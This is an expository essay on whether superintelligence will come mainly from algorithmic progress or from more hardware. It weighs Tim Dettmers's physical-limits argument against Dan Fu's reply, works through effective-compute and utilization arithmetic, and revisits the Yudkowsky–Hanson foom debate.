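# Better ideas or more hardware: the dispute over rationalist and effective-altruist forecasts of superintelligence

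## Ideas and hardware in forecasts of AI

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Some forecasters expect it within a decade, and they give much of the work of getting there to better ideas: new ways to train a model, cleaner data, faster code. A better method lets a developer get more out of chips it already owns, so on this view AI could become much more capable even while chips, electricity and money are scarce. Critics answer that calculation happens in physical machines, and that researchers need those machines both to discover a new method and to profit from it. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, put the criticism most directly and blamed the mistake on effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements behind many of the best-known forecasts. (AGI, artificial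 general intelligence, is an AI that can do what humans can do; authors differ on whether physical work counts.)

The fastest forecasts go back to an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. He argued that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress as AI systems improve their successors. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes how much growth this can involve in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

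Some of these forecasters argue for the power of ideas rather than taking it for granted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold more before power and other constraints stop the growth, probably within a decade. They name chip production, scarce data and hardware delays as further obstacles. Their case for fast progress beyond that point rests on a disputed step, in which AI systems improve AI software with no growth in physical inputs. They give roughly even odds that this loop would drive accelerating progress, as their fastest scenario requires.

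### The two communities

The rationalist community grew up around blogs, mainly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* names the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its founder and describes its purpose as helping people make good decisions and form true beliefs. Effective altruism began at Oxford. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill (co-author of the forecast above) founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists compare causes by how much good each dollar does, and many came to rank preventing an AI catastrophe very high. Thorstad attributes part of that shift away from global health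 and development aid to belief in an intelligence explosion.

Several institutions tie these people to AI forecasting. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI and later turned to its dangers. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024 after 19 years. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, the institute complained in its farewell statement of "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty. Among newer groups, Epoch AI collects data on chips, training runs and test scores, and Forethought, where MacAskill works, studies what would follow if AI did the research. Thorstad names Anthropic, a leading AI company, as one of the places where the idea of an intelligence explosion has influenced thinking about risk.

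Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, count forecasting among four core activities of the wider AI safety community, along with online community-building, safety research and prize competitions. Members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the forecasts with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the same study to warn about monoculture, because a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation can be slow to catch an error its members share.

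AI companies have practical reasons to care who is right. If software alone could drive an explosion, an outsider who only counted chips would miss the warning signs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own data and said the aim was to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing resources.

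The forecasts have become a partisan matter in Washington. Nolan and Forlini describe Trump administration officials attacking effective altruism by name as they resist AI regulation. In a hostile Stanford Review piece, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, but neither this allegation nor the officials' attacks bear on whether the forecasts are correct.

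Members of the two communities also disagree with one another about speed. In November 2026 the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, from the rationalists' forum, disputes the claim that an AI could go from the ability of one human to that of a civilisation in days or hours. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that if each equal step in performance takes exponentially more training text, and developers already use much of what humans have written, the rest will bring only small gains. That argument is weaker now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to gains from synthetic data and from improvements made after the main training run, neither of which depends on more human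 writing.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that performs it. It is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods, data or code that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. To put methods and machines on one scale, forecasters use effective compute:

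effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date

Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of chips that can deliver 10²⁵ FLOP in one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the lab's run after one year would match a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the original methods. After two years it would match one of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a lab that kept the original methods would need 36 times as much hardware to match it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, and at that pace a 36-fold increase takes about three years.

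The same arithmetic matters to governments, which have used training compute as a rough sign of a model's possible capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models of that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and credited algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore miss strong models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only about fifteen months of it.

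Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and 36 times as much of it doesn't make the model 36 times as clever. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance. The example also assumes that researchers could have kept up the sixfold rate on a fixed stock of chips, although that rate comes from a period in which labs were adding hardware quickly.

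MacAskill and Moorhouse expect software to account for a larger share of AI progress over the coming decade than it did in the recent past. Between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, they estimate that physical training compute grew about 10,000-fold, while better algorithms in the main training run added a gain of perhaps 5- to 50-fold, so most of the growth came from hardware. For the coming decade they offer two scenarios, each with another 10,000-fold growth in physical training compute. Effective training compute grows about ten million-fold in the scenario without a software feedback loop and roughly a trillion-fold in the scenario with one, a difference due entirely to software.

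### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. In heating a house, insulation and gas are substitutes, because a better-insulated house needs less gas to stay equally warm. A boiler and gas are complements, because neither heats the house without the other. Many pairs fall somewhere in between, and the relation can change with the quantities. The first layer of insulation saves a lot of gas, but the tenth saves hardly any, and a house with no source of heat will stay cold however much insulation it has.

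The important inputs to AI research are researchers and experiments. To test a new training method, a researcher usually trains trial models with and without it, which takes compute. Suppose AI systems multiplied the number of capable researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same. If thought can substitute for experiments, the researchers could choose their trials more carefully, run them on smaller models and stop the hopeless ones early, and progress might speed up a great deal. If thought and experiments are complements, most of the new researchers would be waiting for compute.

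In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the length of task that AI can complete. They assume that algorithmic progress depends strongly on investment in compute, so in their model a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and an intelligence explosion through software alone is impossible. They state this consequence openly, but it follows from their assumption, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. Their data don't settle whether this assumption is right, because compute and task length both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, with no period in which algorithms improved while hardware stood still.

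Thorstad makes a related point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the other tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs at most ten times faster, because the unchanged tenth still takes as long as before. If experiments took up half of a research project, even instant thinking would only double its pace. Bottlenecks therefore limit acceleration, but the limit may be high, and AI research at ten times its present speed would be an enormous change. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the point. They describe the inputs to training as complementary and warn against projecting performance from many tenfold increases in just one of them.

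### Three kinds of limit

People arguing about whether AI will run into "physical limits" may mean quite different obstacles: a law of physics, the present state of engineering, or cost.

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, so it caps the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better chip technology could raise effective compute by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about 6 in total if it approached Landauer's limit. Physics permits the other 4 orders of magnitude, but achieving them is an engineering problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Thorstad's examples of engineering problems include circuits that overheat when more energy passes through them and transistors only about ten atoms across, which are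 hard to make and begin to show quantum effects.

A company can know exactly how to build a new chip factory and still lack the billions of dollars it costs. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, but it sets aside human constraints, which surely include investors' willingness to fund such growth.

Much of the argument shifts between physical limits on computing and economic or political ones. In 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the idea of superintelligence, granted in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* that computers could keep doubling in power for decades before they met a fundamental physical limit, but he distinguished that from an economic or political limit. In a discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* on LessWrong, one commenter answered an argument about hardware efficiency by asking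 why developers couldn't just build more hardware and feed it more energy. That is a fair reply to a claim about how much a single chip can do, but it turns a question of physics into a question of who will pay for the chips and the power. Thorstad counts the price of chip factories as a physical constraint, though within that category he separates scarce resources from the laws of physics.

Better algorithms don't change Landauer's limit, but they can greatly reduce the computation needed for a given result. Forethought estimates that there is room for about 13 orders of magnitude of improvement in software, far more than in chip technology. This estimate gives little indication of how fast researchers could achieve that improvement or how many experiments they would need.

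### Two questions for each case

Judging how much ideas contributed to any episode that people cite in this dispute requires a comparison, such as the old method on new machines or the new method on old ones. Methods and machines have usually improved together, so it is easy to credit one with gains that came from the other.

The ideas may have needed more hardware to be discovered, if researchers could find them only by running large experiments. They may also have needed it in use. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change as a huge gain and adds that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Measuring that lead on a very large training run will therefore overstate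 how much the same idea could have helped a lab limited to 2017 hardware.

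## Dettmers's case against superintelligence and Fu's reply

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, has spent much of his career making large models run on modest hardware. He is known for his work on quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. When he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* on 10 December 2025, he had already found several ways to make models more efficient, and he thought such improvements were running out.

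Dettmers begins by complaining that people in the Bay Area discuss superintelligence and chips as if they were philosophical thought experiments, a habit he traces to Oxford philosophy mixed with rationalist culture. He writes that their ideas "live entirely in the idea space", his term for the realm of possible ideas, as opposed to the physical world where someone has to carry them out. The engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), makes the same charge in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, drawing on experience of manufacturing, where a chip takes three months to make however fast its designers think. Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true, though, and Dettmers's substantive argument is about chips.

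### The cost of moving data

Dettmers says a computer has to bring information from far away to the place where calculation happens and combine it into something new. With smaller transistors, combining information takes very few resources. Shrinking transistors helps much less with moving data. He says the resources needed for that grow with the square of the distance.

His example is cache memory, the small stores of data that a processor keeps near its arithmetic units. The three levels of cache, L1, L2 and L3, use the same physical technology, but L2 and L3 are larger, so their data lies farther from the core and takes more time and energy to fetch. According to January 2026 slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, an L3 access takes ten times the energy of an L1 access, and an access to memory outside the chip takes 130 to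 260 times as much as an L1 access. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts one 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and reading a single bit from main memory at about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. These figures don't test the square law, but they support the general point well. Dettmers concludes that a manufacturer could easily put enough arithmetic units on one chip to perform ten exaFLOP per second (10¹⁹ operations per second), but that the chip would be useless because memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

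Dettmers then turns to the transformer, which alternates between attention, a step that gathers information from distant parts of a text, and a small network that processes the result locally. These correspond to the two jobs of a computer, and Dettmers thinks the transformer does both in about the simplest way possible, which makes it "close to physically optimal". This argument is weaker than the previous one because he gives no measure of how close the transformer is to the optimum. A design that suits the hardware may also need far more training than another design to learn the same thing, so efficient data flow doesn't establish how much room for improvement remains.

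Dettmers also draws an analogy with brains. An animal's diet limits how large a brain it can feed, and he says that a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking raised human calorie intake, but a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that her gut couldn't absorb enough food if human brains were any larger. He writes that digital computers are close to the same kind of limit. The analogy shows that energy can limit intelligence, but not how close chips are to their own limit. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, while the owner of a data center can buy more power.

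### Linear progress and exponential resources

Dettmers's central claim in the essay is that linear progress in any field needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward takes several times the resources of the step before. His physical reason is that matter takes up space, so the more resources are pooled in one place, the more they get in each other's way. His intellectual reason is that ideas overlap. Two independent ideas may together have ten times the effect of either alone, but an idea that builds on another usually just refines it and adds little. State-space models, for instance, look very different from attention but address the same problem, so he expects little from switching between them.

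Physics is his example of a field where this has already happened. Higher energies at the Large Hadron Collider have mostly ruled theories out, at a cost of billions, and one theoretical physicist, whom he doesn't name, told him that all current theory is either incremental refinement or made-up problems. By the same rule, he argues, an AI that used resources better than humans would still need exponentially more resources for each improvement to itself. It would fill gaps in what people can do without extending the frontier, and runaway self-improvement would not follow.

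The rule is less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose a model gains one point of performance each time its effective compute grows tenfold:

performance = log₁₀(effective compute) + constant

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, performance rises by the same amount every year. Such exponential growth can last a long time. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or three tenfold steps in a little over four years, though it expects some of the conditions behind that growth to fade. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, and at Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold gain per year, they add a tenfold step about every 15 months.

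Dettmers accepts this logic for hardware. He writes that chips used to improve exponentially, which offset the exponential demands of scaling, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. He claims that chip improvements no longer do this. But better algorithms offset those demands in the same way, so his case also requires algorithmic improvements to run out, and his only support for that is the argument about related ideas. Gains plausibly shrink within one line of research, but the argument includes no estimate of how fast they shrink or how many independent lines are left. Formal models of research treat the question quantitatively, and in some of them progress accelerates despite diminishing returns.

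Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the unit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured progress by the length of task that AI can complete, which grew exponentially alongside compute. Test scores that run from 0 to 100 can't show that kind of growth, and there's no obvious reason to treat either unit as the true measure of intelligence.

### One-off features and dated predictions

Dettmers says that GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation, reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving data within the chip, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. For example, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model takes up, and going to 4 halves it again, but a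 designer can't keep halving for long. His own research on number formats, which chipmakers have adopted, persuaded him that 4 bits is the limit. Beyond that he expects only trade-offs, with less memory in exchange for slower calculation or the reverse.

Several of his predictions come with dates:

- Improvements to whole racks and data centers, where engineers arrange how many chips share data, will run out in perhaps 2026 or 2027.
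- Scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, after which further improvement becomes physically infeasible.
- GPUs will not improve meaningfully again, apart from faster memory and better packaging, and a superintelligence wouldn't speed up the development or manufacture of that memory.

The claim about chips already looks doubtful when measured by performance per dollar. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that, by Epoch AI's estimate, this has risen about 49% a year since 2023.

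Dettmers also argues that true AGI would have to do physical work, and he thinks robots will disappoint because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. Factories already automate what is worth automating, he says, and an unsolved task such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt is mostly not worth solving. He expects AI's benefits to come from its spread into ordinary use across the economy, which he sees China pursuing while American labs chase the best model. He may be right about all this, but it has little bearing on superintelligence in the usual sense, which is about mental tasks.

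### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. He is also vice president of kernels (small programs that run directly on a GPU) at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. He worked on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the transformer's attention step, so his specialty is close to Dettmers's. In his essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Fu needs to show only that AGI is possible. Dettmers claims to have found a barrier, so Fu can answer him by showing that there is still room for progress before that barrier.

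Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's three points. First, state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. Second, models lag behind hardware. Those available in late 2025 had been trained on older chips and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs. Third, existing models were already useful for difficult work, such as writing fast GPU kernels with human guidance.

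Fu's second point is that if the models of 2025 seemed to level off, as Dettmers had suggested of Google's Gemini, it was because the new hardware hadn't arrived yet. Fu expects gains from both ideas and chips, so the dispute isn't simply between a believer in one and a believer in the other.

### What full utilization could add

The measure behind Fu's first point is model FLOP utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run puts to use:

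utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training takes about six FLOP per token (a word or piece of one) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). One multiplication and one addition produce the model's prediction, and the other four operations calculate how to correct it. Attention adds a further term that grows with the length of the text. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 60 billion FLOP per token. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so an H100 that processes 3,300 tokens a second while training this model is running at 20% of its rated speed.

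Figures close to Fu's still appear a year later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Other runs do much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests 40% as a minimum target.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of peak. Chips calculate faster when each number has fewer bits, so each number format has its own peak. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training the DeepSeek-V3 design in 8-bit arithmetic at 368 trillion FLOP per second on each H100. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak but about 19% of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so two labs with equally good engineering could report 20% and 40%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026)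 uses the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, and notes that the resulting percentage isn't the share of 8-bit capacity in use.

If Fu's 20% is right, perfect utilization could improve training at most fivefold, which equals about eleven months of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. Like the features on Dettmers's list, this is a gain that developers can make only once. Together AI speaks of unlocking the next order of magnitude, but utilization alone can't deliver that in training. At least another factor of two would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from 4-bit training, which Fu also recommends. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, goes further and expects separate twofold gains from designing models and chips together to multiply to 100-fold. That would take six or seven doublings that don't overlap, whereas Dettmers predicts that such gains will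 overlap.

Nobody will get the full factor of five. According to *Deep Ignorance*, an H100 can attain only about 794.5 trillion FLOP per second in practice, or 80% of its advertised peak, which limits the gain to a factor of four. Chips in a large run also lose time exchanging results. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts that overhead at roughly 10 to 15% for one common method on 64 GPUs, and utilization falls further as clusters grow. More time is lost when machines fail and runs restart, and chips sometimes wait for data. A lab that went from 20% to 40% utilization would double its useful compute, and one that matched the 56% in *Deep Ignorance* would nearly triple it. A factor of two or three seems a more realistic guess than five, and a lab already at 40% has much less to gain.

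Inference appears to offer more, since raising utilization from 5% to 100% would be a twentyfold gain. But utilization is low for the reason Dettmers gives. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists NVIDIA's GB200 chip at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic and its memory at 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. To reach that peak speed, the chip has to perform 1,250 operations on every byte it reads. When a model writes one token for one user, the chip reads each 4-bit parameter, which is half a byte, and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is four operations per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

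The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that each parameter the chip reads is used for all of their requests. By the same arithmetic, the GB200 needs a little over 300 simultaneous requests to stay fully occupied. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. *LatentMoE* gives an example that uses 8 of 128 experts, so an average expert processes a sixteenth of the tokens, and the number of requests needed rises to about 5,000. Fu is right that most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle during inference, for the reason Dettmers gives. Better software can recover part of that capacity, but a provider with few customers will recover less.

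### Where the two agree

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling*. According to the programme's description, they still disagreed about memory and utilization but had come to agree that AI's impact comes from its usefulness and diffusion. Both also thought highly of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even for GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming, and compared working with them to managing interns. Dettmers told listeners they would be left behind if they didn't use agents.

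Their agreement on agents somewhat weakens Dettmers's essay. He had written that a superintelligence could do little to improve the software for running models, because engineers had nearly solved that problem. In September 2026, *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) described how his lab set an agent to work on such software for Apple computers, with one command and no further feedback. The agent produced a version that ran a 35-billion-parameter model at 450 tokens per second. This may still count as filling a gap, since Apple machines get less attention than NVIDIA's, but an AI far short of superintelligence filled it, and the result was evidently worthwhile.

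### How far away the limits are

Some limit on computing surely exists. Dettmers's conclusion also requires the limit to be close, and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit, gives him no help with that. Its formula is:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The 16-bit operation that takes about 150 femtojoules on a modern chip therefore uses some 50 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

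This comparison settles little, because an arithmetic operation erases more than one bit and nobody agrees on how many to count. Today's operation uses about 3 million times the minimum energy if it erases 16 bits, but about 10,000 times the minimum if the circuit discards 5,000 bits in intermediate steps. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) has the same problem with its estimates for an Intel server chip. If each of the chip's 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit in every cycle, the chip was only three orders of magnitude above the limit, and the historical trend would have closed the gap in under 18 years. Less pessimistic assumptions extended that to as much as 60 years. The paper also describes a way around the limit, called reversible computation, in which the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. Such a computation erases nothing, and physicists know of no minimum energy for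 it.

Dettmers never relies on Landauer's limit. The constraints he cites are heat, distance, the manufacture of memory and cost, and any of these could stop progress long before computers reach that thermodynamic limit.

### An earlier deadline

Dettmers had made a version of this argument ten years earlier. In a 2015 blog post he estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain would take at least 10²¹ FLOP per second, and he concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. In 2020, in comments on LessWrong, he went further and called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". His reasons were that nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only so much heat, light has a fixed speed, and smaller printed circuits have more defects. He expected the industry to hit all of these limits "within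 a couple of years" and thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. He thought only quantum computers could still lead to AGI, and if they hadn't done so by about 2037, he put the chance of its ever arriving at zero.

Dettmers used a demanding definition of AGI, under which it makes no silly mistakes. He wrote that he would largely agree with a more optimistic forecaster in the same discussion if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average. Much of his dispute with the rationalists was about the definition of AGI rather than physics.

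In 2021 a LessWrong writer criticized Dettmers's original estimate term by term. Dettmers had multiplied the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches, as though every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. The writer pointed out that a simulation could process each synapse once and then each branch once, so the two numbers of operations should be added rather than multiplied. Dettmers had also allowed 25 operations at each step for the neuron's recent history, when a running record of its state would be enough. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment. These corrections lowered the figure about 50,000-fold, but the writer offered this as a criticism and declined to propose a replacement.

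Commenters on the reply raised a more basic objection, which seems hard for Dettmers to answer. Human-level intelligence may take less compute than imitating a brain, because programmers can use mathematical shortcuts that evolution never found. To show that AGI is impossible, Dettmers needed to estimate the minimum compute it could ever require, and simulating a brain doesn't establish that minimum.

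The peak speed of hardware has since reached Dettmers's 2015 figure. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s, the size Fu had in mind, has a combined peak of 10²¹ FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic. Its real speed would be far lower, and Dettmers called his estimate a minimum. Growth also continued past the limits that he expected within a couple of years of 2020. According to Heffernan, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since then, or some 3,000-fold over five years, although most of that came from more chips and longer runs. In December 2025 Dettmers again predicted that scaling had one or two years left. His earlier miss is a good reason to discount the new date, but it doesn't show that the constraints are imaginary, and growth that depends on buying more chips could still end for lack of money.

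### Software in place of hardware

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers writes that if scaling doesn't bring much larger improvements than research and software do, "hardware becomes a liability and not an asset" for the big labs. He points to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that came close to the best models with far fewer resources, and says such companies might create the best model if they innovate beyond scale. He adds that better inference software could let anyone run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs, in which case the labs' advantage "might vanish overnight".

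This concedes a lot to the forecasters, because if ideas can make a fortune in chips worthless, they can replace hardware on a large scale. Dettmers could answer that software only helps small players catch up with the frontier and that nothing pushes the frontier much further. But a large lab can adopt the same software and run it on more chips. Its hardware becomes a liability only if those extra chips add almost nothing, so the passage depends on the same diminishing returns as the rest of the essay.

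Dettmers's own work is a good test of how far better ideas can replace more hardware. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes how he improved a model with 8 billion parameters, without making it larger, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. At first the model solved almost none of the problems. It kept misspelling the names of functions, so he added a search that found the nearest real name, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands always ended properly raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 25% at the time.

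His team then trained its own coding agents with 32 GPUs, while other groups used hundreds. They saved compute by dropping the usual check that each training example was correct. They picked a random function in working code, told a model that there was a bug near it, and trained on whatever improvements the model came up with. This worked, but the examples came from GLM 4.5-Air, a model Z.ai had already paid to train. The team also increased to 96 GPUs after its first breakthrough, and Dettmers himself says that "you need resources to learn to be resourceful".

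By September 2026 Dettmers was telling students that the future of research doesn't belong to whoever has the most GPUs. The fast model that his lab's agent had worked on stored its parameters at 1.5 bits each, though nine months earlier he had put the limit at 4 bits. His essay had allowed for saving memory at the expense of speed, so this doesn't flatly contradict it, but a lack of memory often keeps a model from running on a desktop machine. His lab's software also runs a 125-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need about 250 gigabytes. The lab used models that other companies had already trained, so its savings apply to running a model and don't reduce the cost of training it.

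## What earlier forecasts assumed: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Cotra

Checking Dettmers's complaint about rationalists and effective altruists against two of their best-known forecasts gives very different results. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could put one AI system far ahead of all others, and the price of chips played little part in his argument. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large effective-altruist foundation, started from the amount of computation needed and assumed that better ideas would reduce it slowly and steadily. Her median date of 2050 now looks about twenty years too late, largely because she underestimated how much better ideas would help.

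### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the speed of AI progress on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008. The foreword to their collected posts describes the question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought they could. He expected a handful of insights into how thinking works to bring enormous gains, so the first project to find them might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many small improvements by many groups. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railroad, and each invention gave other people a starting point for the next.

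Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this for ten years. In 1998 Hanson wrote on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Real programmers need years of reading and practice, so he concluded that little insights matter a great deal. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with a news item about a biologist, Orr, who had found that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation fit an exponential distribution. That finding partly supports both sides, because in an exponential distribution the largest tenth of the steps make up about a third of the total change, and the smaller steps make up the other two-thirds. But the finding is about genes, and progress in AI research may not follow the same pattern.

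The size of insights matters for hardware too. One large, general insight could make an existing computer far more capable, without its owner having to buy another. Small improvements take years to add up, while other people build better machines. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are, meaning insights into thinking in general rather than into particular topics. He had just debated Yudkowsky in person on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience moved from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

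### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn his side of the debate into a problem that economists could work on. He thought the central quantity was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains when it puts more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into improving itself. Suppose an AI makes itself 10% better at programming and uses the new skill to rewrite itself again. Its ability grows without limit if every rewrite adds another 10%, but levels off about 21% above where it started if each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

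Yudkowsky included computing power in his list of investments, but he left open how many chips or how much money any given gain would require, which is the central question for someone like Dettmers. He presented the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its return curves formally and state which ones it thought history had already ruled out. He also discussed evidence from Moore's law (the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip), chess programs and human evolution.

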